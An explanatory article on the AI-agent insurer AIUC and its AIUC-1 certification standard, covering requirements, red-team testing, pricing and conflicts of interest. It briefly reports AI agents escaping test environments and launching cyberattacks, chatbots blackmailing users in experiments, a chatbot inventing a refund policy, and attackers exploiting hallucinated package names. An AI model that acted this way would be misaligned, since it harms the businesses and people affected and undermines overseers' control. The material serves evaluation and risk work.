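# The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC): insuring AI agents and the AIUC-1 standard

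## Who founded AIUC, and the gap in insurance it set out to fill

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco startup that arranges insurance for AI agents. It also publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and tests agents against it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds or changing code, with little or no human approval of each step. Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk and at what price. The company launched publicly in July 2025, arguing that large businesses hold back from using agents because they can't tell which ones to trust or who will pay when one fails.

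In the best-known failure of this kind, an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy the airline did not have. The passenger went to a tribunal in British Columbia, which ruled against the airline in 2024. The mistake cost Air Canada only CAD 812, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The chatbot could only talk, but an agent in the same job could have paid the refund itself and kept paying it to everyone who asked until somebody noticed.

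Air Canada, which had deployed the chatbot, bore the loss, as businesses that deploy someone else's AI often do. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers of large models offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers promise to cover claims against their customers. The cap still applies to claims of defamation or hiring discrimination, so the business that deployed the system bears any loss above it.

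A business would normally pass a risk like this to a carrier, the insurance company that issues a policy and pays claims from its own capital. The price of the policy, called the premium, usually buys a year's cover. The policy sets out which losses the carrier will pay for and up to what limit. It also contains exclusions, clauses that remove particular kinds of loss, and a carrier can add new ones to a standard policy through an amendment called an endorsement. A business doesn't need insurance for a single loss of CAD 812, but it could if the same mistake were repeated ten thousand times. Whether the carrier paid would then depend heavily on how the policy's wording treated AI.

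### Silent coverage, and the move to exclude AI

Until recently, the insurance policies that businesses hold usually didn't mention AI, because insurers wrote most of them before generative AI came into wide use. These policies neither include nor exclude losses that an AI system causes. They may turn out to cover such losses because nobody thought to exclude them, which is called silent coverage.

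In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that a company may hold cyber insurance and still not know whether the carrier would pay for a weakness that AI had introduced. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC. CSIS reports general agreement that the broad wording of older policies does cover AI, but a table it reproduces from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, suggests that this is too optimistic. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight common lines of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 count as available cover, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. Some of the exclusions probably have little to do with AI (only specialist policies pay for patent infringement, for instance). Still, a company that expects its existing policies to pay for whatever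 its AI does is likely to be wrong in many cases.

AI agents make the wording of conventional insurance policies harder to apply. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warned that disputes may already be forming over policies that weren't designed for agents. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, explained that most cyber policies envisage a specific security event, such as an employee stealing company data they had no permission to access. An agent that does damage using access its owner gave it does not obviously fit. It is also unclear whether an autonomous system can count as an attacker under a typical policy's definitions. By August 2026, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policy language. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed that some of their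 agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction, though nobody reported damage.

AIUC and CSIS do agree that carriers have not charged for the risk. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers have left AI out of their prices because they do not know how to price it, and CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re saying the same about general liability policies. Insurers rely on records of past losses, and there are few for agents. Rajiv Dattani, another AIUC founder, said in the same interview that a carrier relying on historical data would be building a product for the time before large language models. Many current losses may also never reach an insurer. Citing a study by the accounting firm EY, Dattani put typical AI losses at around a million dollars for large enterprises and thousands or tens of thousands for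 smaller firms, and said companies often write off the small ones.

To show how widely the losses vary, CSIS lists four cases, ranging from Air Canada's CAD 812 to $1.5 billion, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. Only the Air Canada case is a completed loss from a system that told a customer something untrue. Arup, an engineering firm, lost $25 million to a fraud that used a deepfake of its executives. The $1.5 billion is Anthropic's settlement of a copyright case, and the $110 million against Google is a defamation claim, which is not yet a loss. This does little to weaken CSIS's conclusion, since one small case gives insurers even less to base a premium on than four scattered ones.

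According to CSIS, a more fundamental problem than the shortage of data is that carriers cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it claims to have exist. AIUC's testing is aimed at this problem.

Insurers have an obvious reason to stop covering a risk they don't charge for. In 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI. Its exclusion for commercial general liability, the basic policy for injury or damage that a business causes to others, took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions of their own in 2026. The news site The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.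 Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because a claimant asserted that AI played a part.

Insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it. AIG filed for one but has said it has no current plans to apply it. Other carriers cover AI losses but cap them at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. It is therefore hard to say how many businesses have lost cover. CSIS expects the change to show when policies renew, and thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which exclusions are the norm.

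### The cyber-insurance precedent

Kvist expects AI insurance to develop the way cyber insurance did. He told The Cognitive Revolution that leaked data and interrupted business were already familiar harms when companies came to depend on computers, but that computers changed how often they happened and how severe they were, and nobody was sure whether existing policies covered them. Insurers and their customers spent years suing one another over the question. Insurers eventually made cyber coverage a separate product with its own structure and price, and AIUC's founders want to be early as the same happens with AI.

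CSIS accepts the comparison with cyber insurance and calls it the industry's dominant way of thinking about AI. By its account, narrow exclusions appeared in the late 1990s and a standalone specialty market followed in the 2010s. But the market took roughly twenty years to mature, and even then underwriters had no good way to verify their customers' security practices. AIUC is a startup and can't wait that long, so it is betting that it can shorten the process by first building the standard and tests that cyber insurance never had.

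Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that Kvist, when AIUC launched, predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent liability insurance by 2030. In estimates cited by Rooprai and Saini, the reinsurer Munich Re put the entire cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach about $28 billion in 2030. Kvist's figure would make agent insurance about eighteen times the size of cyber insurance that year. The history of cyber insurance gives no reason to expect such growth, and the prediction is best read as part of a pitch.

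### The founders and their backers

Kvist joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the large-scale risks of AI, and *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) identifies him as a founding member of the center. Konrad places him on the safety-first side of the argument over how fast AI should advance, but Kvist rejects the division. He said in *What Will You Build For*, an interview series from Cosmos Institute, whose venture arm backs AIUC, that progress and security support each other, and that a serious accident could stall AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl stalled nuclear power.

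Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he led work on the global insurance sector. He was then chief operating officer of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. He had therefore worked in both insurance and AI evaluation, the two fields AIUC tries to combine. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, had founded a consumer underwriting business. Insurance Journal and Goldman give matching accounts of all three careers.

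Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, but the published biographies place neither of the other two founders there. Press coverage can still make AIUC sound like an offshoot of Anthropic. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), for example, opens with "an early Anthropic employee" launching an insurance firm. AIUC has other ties to Anthropic. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, invested in AIUC, and Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's deputy head of information security was deeply involved in shaping the standard. The founders say their method would also apply to developers of large models, so AIUC could one day assess a company whose people helped fund it and shape its standard.

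AIUC was founded in 2024, according to Emergence's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page on the investor's website, and Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an entry in a database of private investments. Preqin gives the legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. According to *AIUC Trademark*, a listing of the company's trademark application, Caliber Labs first used the name AIUC on 23 July 2025, the day of the launch. Anyone who dates AIUC to 2025 is probably counting from that day.

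On the same day, AIUC announced that it had raised $15 million in a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment. NFDG, the fund of former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, led the round. The venture firms Emergence and Terrain also invested, as did Mann and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. Konrad also lists Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, as an investor. Preqin values the company at $57.43 million including the new money, which would mean that the investors bought about a quarter of it. Kvist told Goldman that GitHub's customers had been wary of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, because of intellectual-property risks, and that Friedman had spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance startup to back.

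In *AIUC $40m*, a later post from September, the AI governance adviser Neely (2026) states that AIUC has raised $40 million and cites an interview with Kvist on the podcast Latent Space. Neely names no investors and doesn't say when the money was raised, so the $40 million could be a new round or a running total made up of the $15 million seed round and $25 million raised afterward. StartupIntros' *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an undated directory entry, mentions only the $15 million, but it may predate any later investment. Until the company or an investor announces the terms, the seed round is the only firmly documented funding.

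### What AIUC sells, and why a vendor would buy it

AIUC sells certification and liability insurance, mostly to software companies that build AI agents and sometimes to large businesses that build their own. Certification is a finding, valid for a year, that a particular agent meets the AIUC-1 standard. AIUC designs the insurance, and established carriers back it with their own capital. Vendors buy mainly to help sell their agents. A bank or hospital considering an agent cannot easily vet it, so it asks the vendor a long series of questions and sometimes decides not to buy because the answers don't resolve its doubts. If the vendor publishes an account of its own security, the buyer has no independent check on it. If the vendor promises to pay for any damage, it may be too young a company to have the money. Certification by a third party and a policy from an established insurer are meant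 to address these two problems.

Kvist says agents in particular need this because of what their makers promise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a general chatbot comes with no specific commitment about what it will get right, whereas the vendor of a customer-support agent may promise to resolve a stated share of a client's tickets and, by implication, not to embarrass the client while doing so. He made the same point in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a video from Orrick, the law firm that helped write AIUC-1, saying that once a company offers to do the work, somebody has to take responsibility for it.

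AIUC modeled its certificate on SOC 2, a widely used audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data. An outside auditor examines the company's controls, and the company shows the report to prospective buyers instead of answering the same security questions each time. SOC 2 gave startups a way to win the trust of large customers, and AIUC promotes its standard as "SOC-2 for AI agents," according to Insurance Journal.

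The early customers that Kvist named to The Cognitive Revolution were Ada and Intercom, which make customer-support agents, Cognition, which makes a coding agent, and Recraft, which generates images. He called them founding technical contributors, so they also helped develop the standard. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, took out what AIUC presented as the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

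Some evidence of demand comes from outside AIUC's circle. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six large markets, and CSIS reports that more than 90 percent saw a need for cover against AI risks. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. The Association represents insurers, and respondents weren't committing to buy anything, but those percentages are high. The vendors who would have to pay for certification are less united. When Konrad asked startup founders about AIUC in the week of its launch, some were optimistic, and others suspected a "new racket" that they would have to pay into.

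## What AIUC-1 requires and how an agent is certified

AIUC attached the full text of AIUC-1 to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) released on 15 July 2026. This version has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another customer |
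| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorized privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from making unauthorized tool calls (instructions to other software, such as a payment system) |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve each kind of significant change to the system |
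| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse of the agent for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks |

Published counts of AIUC-1's requirements differ because AIUC keeps revising the standard. LatticeFlow's catalog entry, *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, lists 49 for the January 2026 version, and the July revision added two, bringing the total to 51. Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial guide to an earlier version, also lists 51, probably because it includes two requirements that AIUC merged into others in early 2026. Other writers say "50-plus."

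### What is mandatory

Each requirement comes with a list of controls, the specific measures that would satisfy it. AIUC divides them into things a vendor should do and things it may do. Its filing gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The vendor would have to show how it restricts the agent to approved tools, what limits it puts on transactions, and what records it keeps of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which the vendor can leave out, so a certified agent could issue refunds up to the vendor's limit without anyone approving them.

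AIUC also marks at least five whole requirements as optional. Two are a quality management system and documents describing how the vendor's main AI systems work. The other three are flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring outputs across the vendor's risk categories, and letting users pause or stop the agent. A buyer could assume those three are compulsory. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author belongs to AIUC's consortium of advisers, described them as requirements before the July revision. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop AIUC-1, also lists human review as part of the safety domain. Other requirements do call for activity logs and for alerts when an agent oversteps its permissions, so a vendor can't leave an agent entirely unwatched. But a buyer who wants a person to see risky outputs would need to ask whether the vendor chose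 that option.

The requirements also depend on what the agent can do. According to Resilient Cyber, an agent that only generates text faces a different set from one that runs code and browses the web.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, warned in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. The July text of the standard supports his warning about the society domain. To meet either of that domain's two requirements, a vendor should supply the results of tests that the underlying model's developer ran, but filtering or monitoring its own users' requests is optional. A vendor that builds on a large laboratory's model could therefore meet both requirements with the laboratory's test results.

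His warning applies less well to the safety domain, which includes quarterly outside tests for harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's job, and other risks the vendor has identified. Resilient Cyber is skeptical of both the safety and society domains for a different reason, calling safety "incredibly opaque and subjective" and society aspirational for most companies.

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC met more than 500 people at companies deploying AI while it drew up the standard, and that societal harms caused the most disagreement. Few companies buying a coding tool worry about whether it could help someone launch a cyberattack on a third party. AIUC included such harms anyway, because one serious incident could set back the whole industry, but it tried to keep the cost of checking low. Accepting the model developer's tests keeps that cost down, but it also means that AIUC-1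 adds little scrutiny of its own to the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

### The July 2026 revision

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In July 2026 it added two mandatory requirements for agents that write code. One covers passwords and other secrets, which an agent might copy into a program or a log where outsiders can find them. The other, numbered B010, requires vendors to "promote secure patterns and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code."

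To meet B010, a vendor should have three kinds of safeguards. Some steer the agent away from common weaknesses in web applications, such as database queries that let an attacker slip in commands. Others make the agent use established methods for logging users in and controlling their access, instead of inventing its own. The rest cover dependencies, the packages of other people's code that a program relies on. A coding agent sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices can publish malware under that name, and anyone who then follows the agent's recommendation installs it. AIUC-1 suggests checking that a package exists before including it in the code, but this doesn't help once the attacker has published the malware. It also suggests guarding against abandoned packages and ones with deceptively similar names. These are all examples, and vendors can choose other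 measures.

Another weakness of B010 is that, although it requires safeguards, none of the requirements for outside testing mentions insecure code. AIUC's quarterly tests would presumably cover insecure code only if the vendor had listed it among its own risks.

The revision shows that AIUC can respond to a new kind of product within months, which formal standards bodies rarely do. The quarterly schedule implies another revision in October 2026, but it isn't clear whether AIUC published one.

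### From gap analysis to certificate

Certification starts with a gap analysis. Before signing a contract, AIUC compares the vendor's public information with the standard, then checks the vendor against each requirement. Kvist said AIUC can do this within 24 hours. The analysis gives both sides an estimate of the work and sets the price, which he agreed runs from five figures to six, depending mostly on the product. AIUC's largest customer at the time had thousands of employees and needed only a few hours from its security team. The smallest had two or three employees when it started, and AIUC had to help it put the safeguards in place.

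Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 never defines "AI agent," so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which tools, data and uses the assessment covers. A vendor could certify its most limited agent and let customers assume the certificate applied to the others.

In its filing, though not in the standard, AIUC proposed defining an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. The filing also argued that an assessment of an agent should cover the complete system, including model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and the points at which a person must approve an action. It added that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a bank has set the agent up properly. AIUC and Zeltser therefore agree that buyers should check that the assessment covered the agent and setup they intend to use. Kvist said AIUC was experimenting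 with certifying agents inside a particular customer's environment, which would remove much of the doubt for buyers whose vendors pay for it.

Reviewers next search the vendor's code and internal policies for technical, legal and operational safeguards. A technical safeguard might be a groundedness filter, which checks an agent's answers against source material to catch false statements. An operational safeguard might be a plan for how staff will respond to a serious failure.

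According to AIUC's July 2026 description, accredited auditors assess these controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews all the material and issues the certificate. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a service page from the British standards body BSI, is consistent with this account and describes BSI's role as auditing a vendor's governance, policies and operational controls. Under the quarterly testing requirements, vendors must appoint "expert third parties" and keep records of their independence. In practice, the third party is AIUC, which is independent of the vendor but also wrote the standard, issues the certificate and arranges the insurance.

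AIUC bases its red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent fail, on a database of incidents. These include public failures such as Air Canada's and more speculative research findings, such as chatbots that tried to blackmail users under experimental conditions. AIUC sorts the incidents by type of harm and type of attack, adds newly discovered ways of getting around a model's restrictions, and tests the agent on the resulting scenarios. There are thousands of these scenarios, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*. This testing is the most valuable part of the process because it can reveal that a vendor's filter doesn't work, which reading the vendor's policies wouldn't.

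The vendor then fixes what failed, and AIUC tests again, often over two or three rounds. Kvist said that an agent sometimes fails against up to 25 percent of certain kinds of attack in the first round, and that this rate often falls by 90 percent after the vendor adds filters or monitoring. If both figures apply to the same attacks, the failure rate drops to 2.5 percent. But many attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 2.5 percent chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 28 attempts and about a 92 percent chance within 100. Limits on repeated queries are therefore important, and AIUC-1 calls for them too.

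Kvist didn't say how many agents or attacks the figures were based on, or which kinds of attack reached 25 percent. The figures also come from the company that sells the tests and helps vendors fix the problems it finds.

A bigger problem is that a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how an agent would hold up against people who adapt to its defenses. Labenz raised this with Kvist, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. As Labenz described it, developers can tune a defense to stop known attacks, but attackers soon find ways around it, and the study's human red teamers beat essentially every defense. If AIUC repeats the same attacks after the repairs, a 90 percent fall could mean little more than that the vendor has fixed the faults those attacks exposed.

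Kvist replied that there was no neat answer. AIUC adds new incidents and research to its tests each quarter, and when to stop testing is a judgment about cost and confidence. He pointed out that cybersecurity has the same problem, since any system can be breached with enough effort. His answer is reasonable, but it includes no estimate of how a certified agent would fare against a determined attacker.

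The process produces a report of the vendor's safeguards and test results, which the vendor can show to buyers. Kvist said that AIUC-1 relies heavily on disclosure because a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks, so the buyer makes the final decision. Perhaps for the same reason, none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate, though AIUC may apply one when it reviews the results. Two certified agents could have quite different failure rates, and a buyer would have to read their reports to find out.

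The vendor must undergo technical tests every quarter to keep its certificate for the full year. Resilient Cyber considers this a major improvement on annual audits, since an agent's behavior can change whenever the vendor updates the model or adds a tool. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. If a vendor replaces the model the day after a test, it must run its own tests and have a named person approve the change, but it doesn't need outside testing until the next quarter.

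### The auditors, and how AIUC-1 compares with older frameworks

Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, according to Zeltser. Coalfire (2026) announced a provisional accreditation in May 2026, and Sensiba (2026) announced a full one on 4 November. Zeltser worries about competition among such firms, because the vendor picks its auditor and auditors want repeat business. He says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC's own testing limits this risk, because a lenient auditor can't change the test results, but one could still accept weak evidence for the plans, policies and records that make up most of the accountability domain.

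AIUC-1 examines the agent itself, unlike the older frameworks that buyers are likely to know. ISO 42001, an international standard, certifies the system a company uses to manage its AI, and a company can meet it without having its agents tested against attacks. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance and offers no certificate. Resilient Cyber complains that neither framework mentions agents. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, because together they cover the management system and the agent.

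ISO 42001 certification is more independent than AIUC-1 certification. ANAB, an outside accreditation body, accredited Sensiba to certify companies against ISO 42001 in May 2025. AIUC itself accredited Sensiba for AIUC-1, so no outside body vouches for Sensiba's competence in that role. The entry *AIUC-1* on arc42's software-quality reference site similarly cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company.

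AIUC doesn't directly defend this arrangement in its filing. It discloses a commercial interest in outside assessments and says that assessors should be open about their independence and conflicts of interest. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence." That warning applies to AIUC, which runs the technical tests for every certificate it issues. The founders' main answer to doubts about their incentives is that AIUC loses money when the agents it insures fail.

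*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, in October 2026 to offer what the two call an independent review of business risk from AI. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the offering as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. The AICPA's involvement could make the audits more rigorous, but it would answer Zeltser's objection only if the AICPA or another outside body took over accrediting the auditors.

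### Adoption

Most evidence of adoption comes from companies announcing their own certificates. KPMG said it was the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability. Fieldguide, a software company, added AIUC-1 to the ISO 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report it already had. On 18 November 2026, BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn certification, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. Companies could still claim to be first in their categories, which suggests that certificates were uncommon in those markets.

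AIUC has also recruited many potential buyers as advisers. According to the company description in KPMG's announcement, its consortium includes more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. Resilient Cyber names Salesforce, JPMorgan and Oracle among the members. These companies could quickly create demand for the certificate if they asked vendors for it. Zeltser considers such requests the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified. However, a company's membership doesn't show that it requires AIUC-1 from its suppliers.

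## How the insurance is priced, and who pays when an agent fails

AI agents have produced too few claims for carriers to base prices on, so AIUC proposes to use its red-team results. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that the tests create "a massive pool of synthetic data" about how an agent will behave, which carriers can put into their pricing models. If an agent leaks customer records in some share of the attacks, the carrier can estimate how often it would leak them in use. The carrier already knows from its other business what a leak or a lawsuit tends to cost. AIUC runs its tests thousands of times because an agent can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a carrier needs to know the range of likely losses as well as the average.

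In a hypothetical example, a customer-support agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a year, and in 1 of every 10,000 somebody says something that could make it fail, such as asking for another customer's records. That makes 100 risky conversations. If the agent fails in 25 percent of them and each failure costs $20,000, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the vendor adds safeguards that cut the failure rate to 2.5 percent, the expected loss falls to $50,000. The carrier would add its own costs and a margin to either figure, but the premium could still fall by several hundred thousand dollars, which is probably more than the vendor paid for certification.

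AIUC said at its launch that the price and availability of insurance would depend on the audit, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, adds that a safer agent would get a better limit and retention (the first part of any loss, which the policyholder pays). Vendors choose the three to five risks that worry them most and buy cover for those, according to TBPN Digest. AIUC hasn't published a premium or a pricing formula, so it isn't clear how much a better test result saves a policyholder.

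Dattani also proposed parametric cover, which pays a sum fixed in advance as soon as a defined event occurs. For example, the carrier might pay $1 million whenever an agent's behavior falls outside agreed bounds. Nobody would have to wait for a court to settle the size of the loss, and the carrier would know the cost of each failure before it sold the policy. But the real loss could be much larger or smaller than $1 million, and the contract would have to define misbehavior precisely enough for both sides to agree it had happened, which is harder for a conversation than for a flood, whose height can be measured. It isn't clear whether any policies sold so far are parametric.

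### What testing cannot supply

Red teaming supplies only one of the numbers in the example, the failure rate. The estimate that 1 in 10,000 conversations is risky has to come from real use. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the repaired agent's expected loss is back at $500,000, and a carrier that priced it at $50,000 has undercharged by a factor of ten. The share of risky conversations also varies between customers, since a bank's agent probably attracts more fraudsters than a furniture shop's even if both run the same software. Public incident reports don't help much, because they rarely include the number of conversations that went well.

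TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers this data. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that somebody is always underwriting the risk. For example, a hospital that deploys an agent has already guessed that the benefits outweigh the likely losses. He thinks insurers will guess better than hospitals. He is probably right, but a carrier that guesses wrong loses money on every policy it sold at the wrong price, not just on one agent as a hospital would.

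Testing agents one at a time also can't show how many of them will fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the research group GovAI, warns that insurers could face many losses at once because so many agents depend on a few developers' models. Suppose carriers insure 100 vendors like the one in the example, all with repaired agents. They should expect about $5 million in claims a year, and if the failures are unrelated, the total will usually be within about $600,000 of that. Now suppose all 100 agents run on the same model, and shortly after they pass their quarterly tests, an update to the model undoes the safeguards. Every agent goes back to failing 25 percent of the time for three months, until AIUC's next tests catch the problem. Claims for the year would then come to about $16 million.

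### Who pays a claim

The insurance carrier pays claims, not AIUC. "Why You Should Join" describes a support agent that gives out several thousand dollars in unauthorized refunds after someone changes its refund tool. The retailer using the agent recovers the money from the vendor, and the carrier pays the vendor's loss above the retention (the amount the vendor covers itself) and up to the limit. The carrier might pay nothing on a loss that small, because retentions on business policies are often higher.

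If a policy has a $100,000 retention and a $5 million limit, and an agent causes $8 million of damage, the vendor pays the first $100,000 and the carrier pays the next $5 million. The vendor also bears the remaining $2.9 million, or the retailer does if the vendor can't pay or its contract caps what it owes.

In November 2025 Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers, which bear the losses. He said the insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so large losses would leave AIUC with little or nothing. AIUC preferred this to paying claims itself because established insurers have more capital and spread it over many kinds of risk.

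It is uncertain whether AIUC has since become a managing general agent. In Security & GRC Decoded's *The Trust Gap in AI*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dattani said that insurers at Lloyd's of London had built a dedicated errors-and-omissions policy with AIUC for certified companies. (Errors-and-omissions insurance covers a business whose product or service costs a client money.) He said the insurers pay AIUC a fee for its certification data, but they could do this without letting AIUC issue policies. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI security testing, describes AIUC as a managing general agent but attributes this to media reports that it doesn't identify.

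Mindgard also names Beazley as one of the carriers, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The claim is consistent with Dattani's account because Beazley is one of the many separate insurers that take on risks in the Lloyd's marketplace. However, Mindgard gives no source that a reader could check, and AIUC describes its partners only in general terms.

Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* attributes the reported $50 million limit to AIUC, along with the statement that "the world's most trusted insurers" back the policies. VentureBeat reported at the launch that AIUC was still developing its partnerships with insurers, and quoted Kvist saying that the policies "are going to be backed" by them. AIUC was therefore advertising a $50 million maximum before it had announced any policy, and individual policies could have much lower limits. Even the maximum might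 not cover the worst accidents AIUC has in mind. According to Neely, the company's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage.

Some news coverage also blurs the difference between being certified and being insured. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, wrote that customers using a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's, and that "certification and liability arrive together." But as Dattani described it, a company gets certified and may then decide to buy insurance. Lovable, which makes a coding agent, didn't mention insurance when it announced its certificate in July (Lovable, 2026). Customers who want cover should ask to see the policy.

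### The ElevenLabs policy

The best-documented case is the policy that ElevenLabs, the AI voice company, took out in February 2026, the first backed by AIUC-1. ElevenLabs announced that its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk, and that the results gave insurers the risk profile they needed. The policy covers ElevenLabs' voice agents, which its customers use for work such as support, sales and scheduling. The policy was already known to cover hallucinations and data leaks, and TBPN Digest also lists unauthorized advice.

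Each category had about 417 tests on average. If an agent passed all 417, and the tests were a fair sample of the attacks it would face, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents' robustness, but it doesn't say how many tests the agents failed or how the results changed after repairs.

ElevenLabs also doesn't name the carrier or disclose the premium, limit, retention or exclusions. It doesn't discuss claims either, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy has ever paid anything. It is also unclear whether the policy covers agents that customers build on the platform. ElevenLabs says its customers have deployed more than three million agents, and that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way toward certification. One customer, whose agent answers property inquiries, finished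 the rest in four weeks. That suggests a customer's agent needs its own certificate, and perhaps its own policy.

Kvist said in the announcement that ElevenLabs was the first company to prove that the model "works at scale." The deal showed that a well-known vendor would buy the insurance and that a carrier would sell it. The carrier needs several years of claims history to know whether the price was right. TBPN Digest's headline calls the policy the world's first AI insurance policy, which seems to conflict with the launch of AI liability insurance by Armilla, a Canadian rival, in April 2025.

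### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, and the company seeking the certificate pays AIUC. Zeltser considers this arrangement the most consequential problem with AIUC-1. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy, told Mindgard that every buyer should understand the arrangement before committing.

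Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose bonds they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Labenz raised the same comparison and pointed out that a company unhappy with one agency could switch to another, so strict agencies risked losing customers. AIUC's certificate has no close competitor, but a vendor that finds AIUC-1 too demanding can choose a different standard or do without one.

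Kvist replied that a rating agency such as Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas AIUC would lose money when agents failed. Dattani made a similar argument to Security & GRC Decoded, saying that AIUC has every reason to keep the standard high because its revenue depends on pricing the insurance well.

We can test this reply with invented figures. The 100 vendors with repaired agents each pay a $100,000 premium, so the carriers collect $10 million. The carriers spend $2 million on running costs and $5 million on claims, leaving a profit of $3 million. If AIUC takes a 20 percent commission on that profit, it earns $600,000.

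AIUC then considers certifying and insuring one more vendor, whose agent still fails in 25 percent of risky conversations. This vendor also pays $100,000, but the carriers should expect $500,000 in claims and $20,000 in running costs. Their expected profit falls by $420,000, and AIUC's commission falls by $84,000. If AIUC charges $50,000 for the certificate, it is better off refusing the vendor. The founders' reply therefore holds for ordinary losses, if the vendor buys the insurance and AIUC's commission depends on profit.

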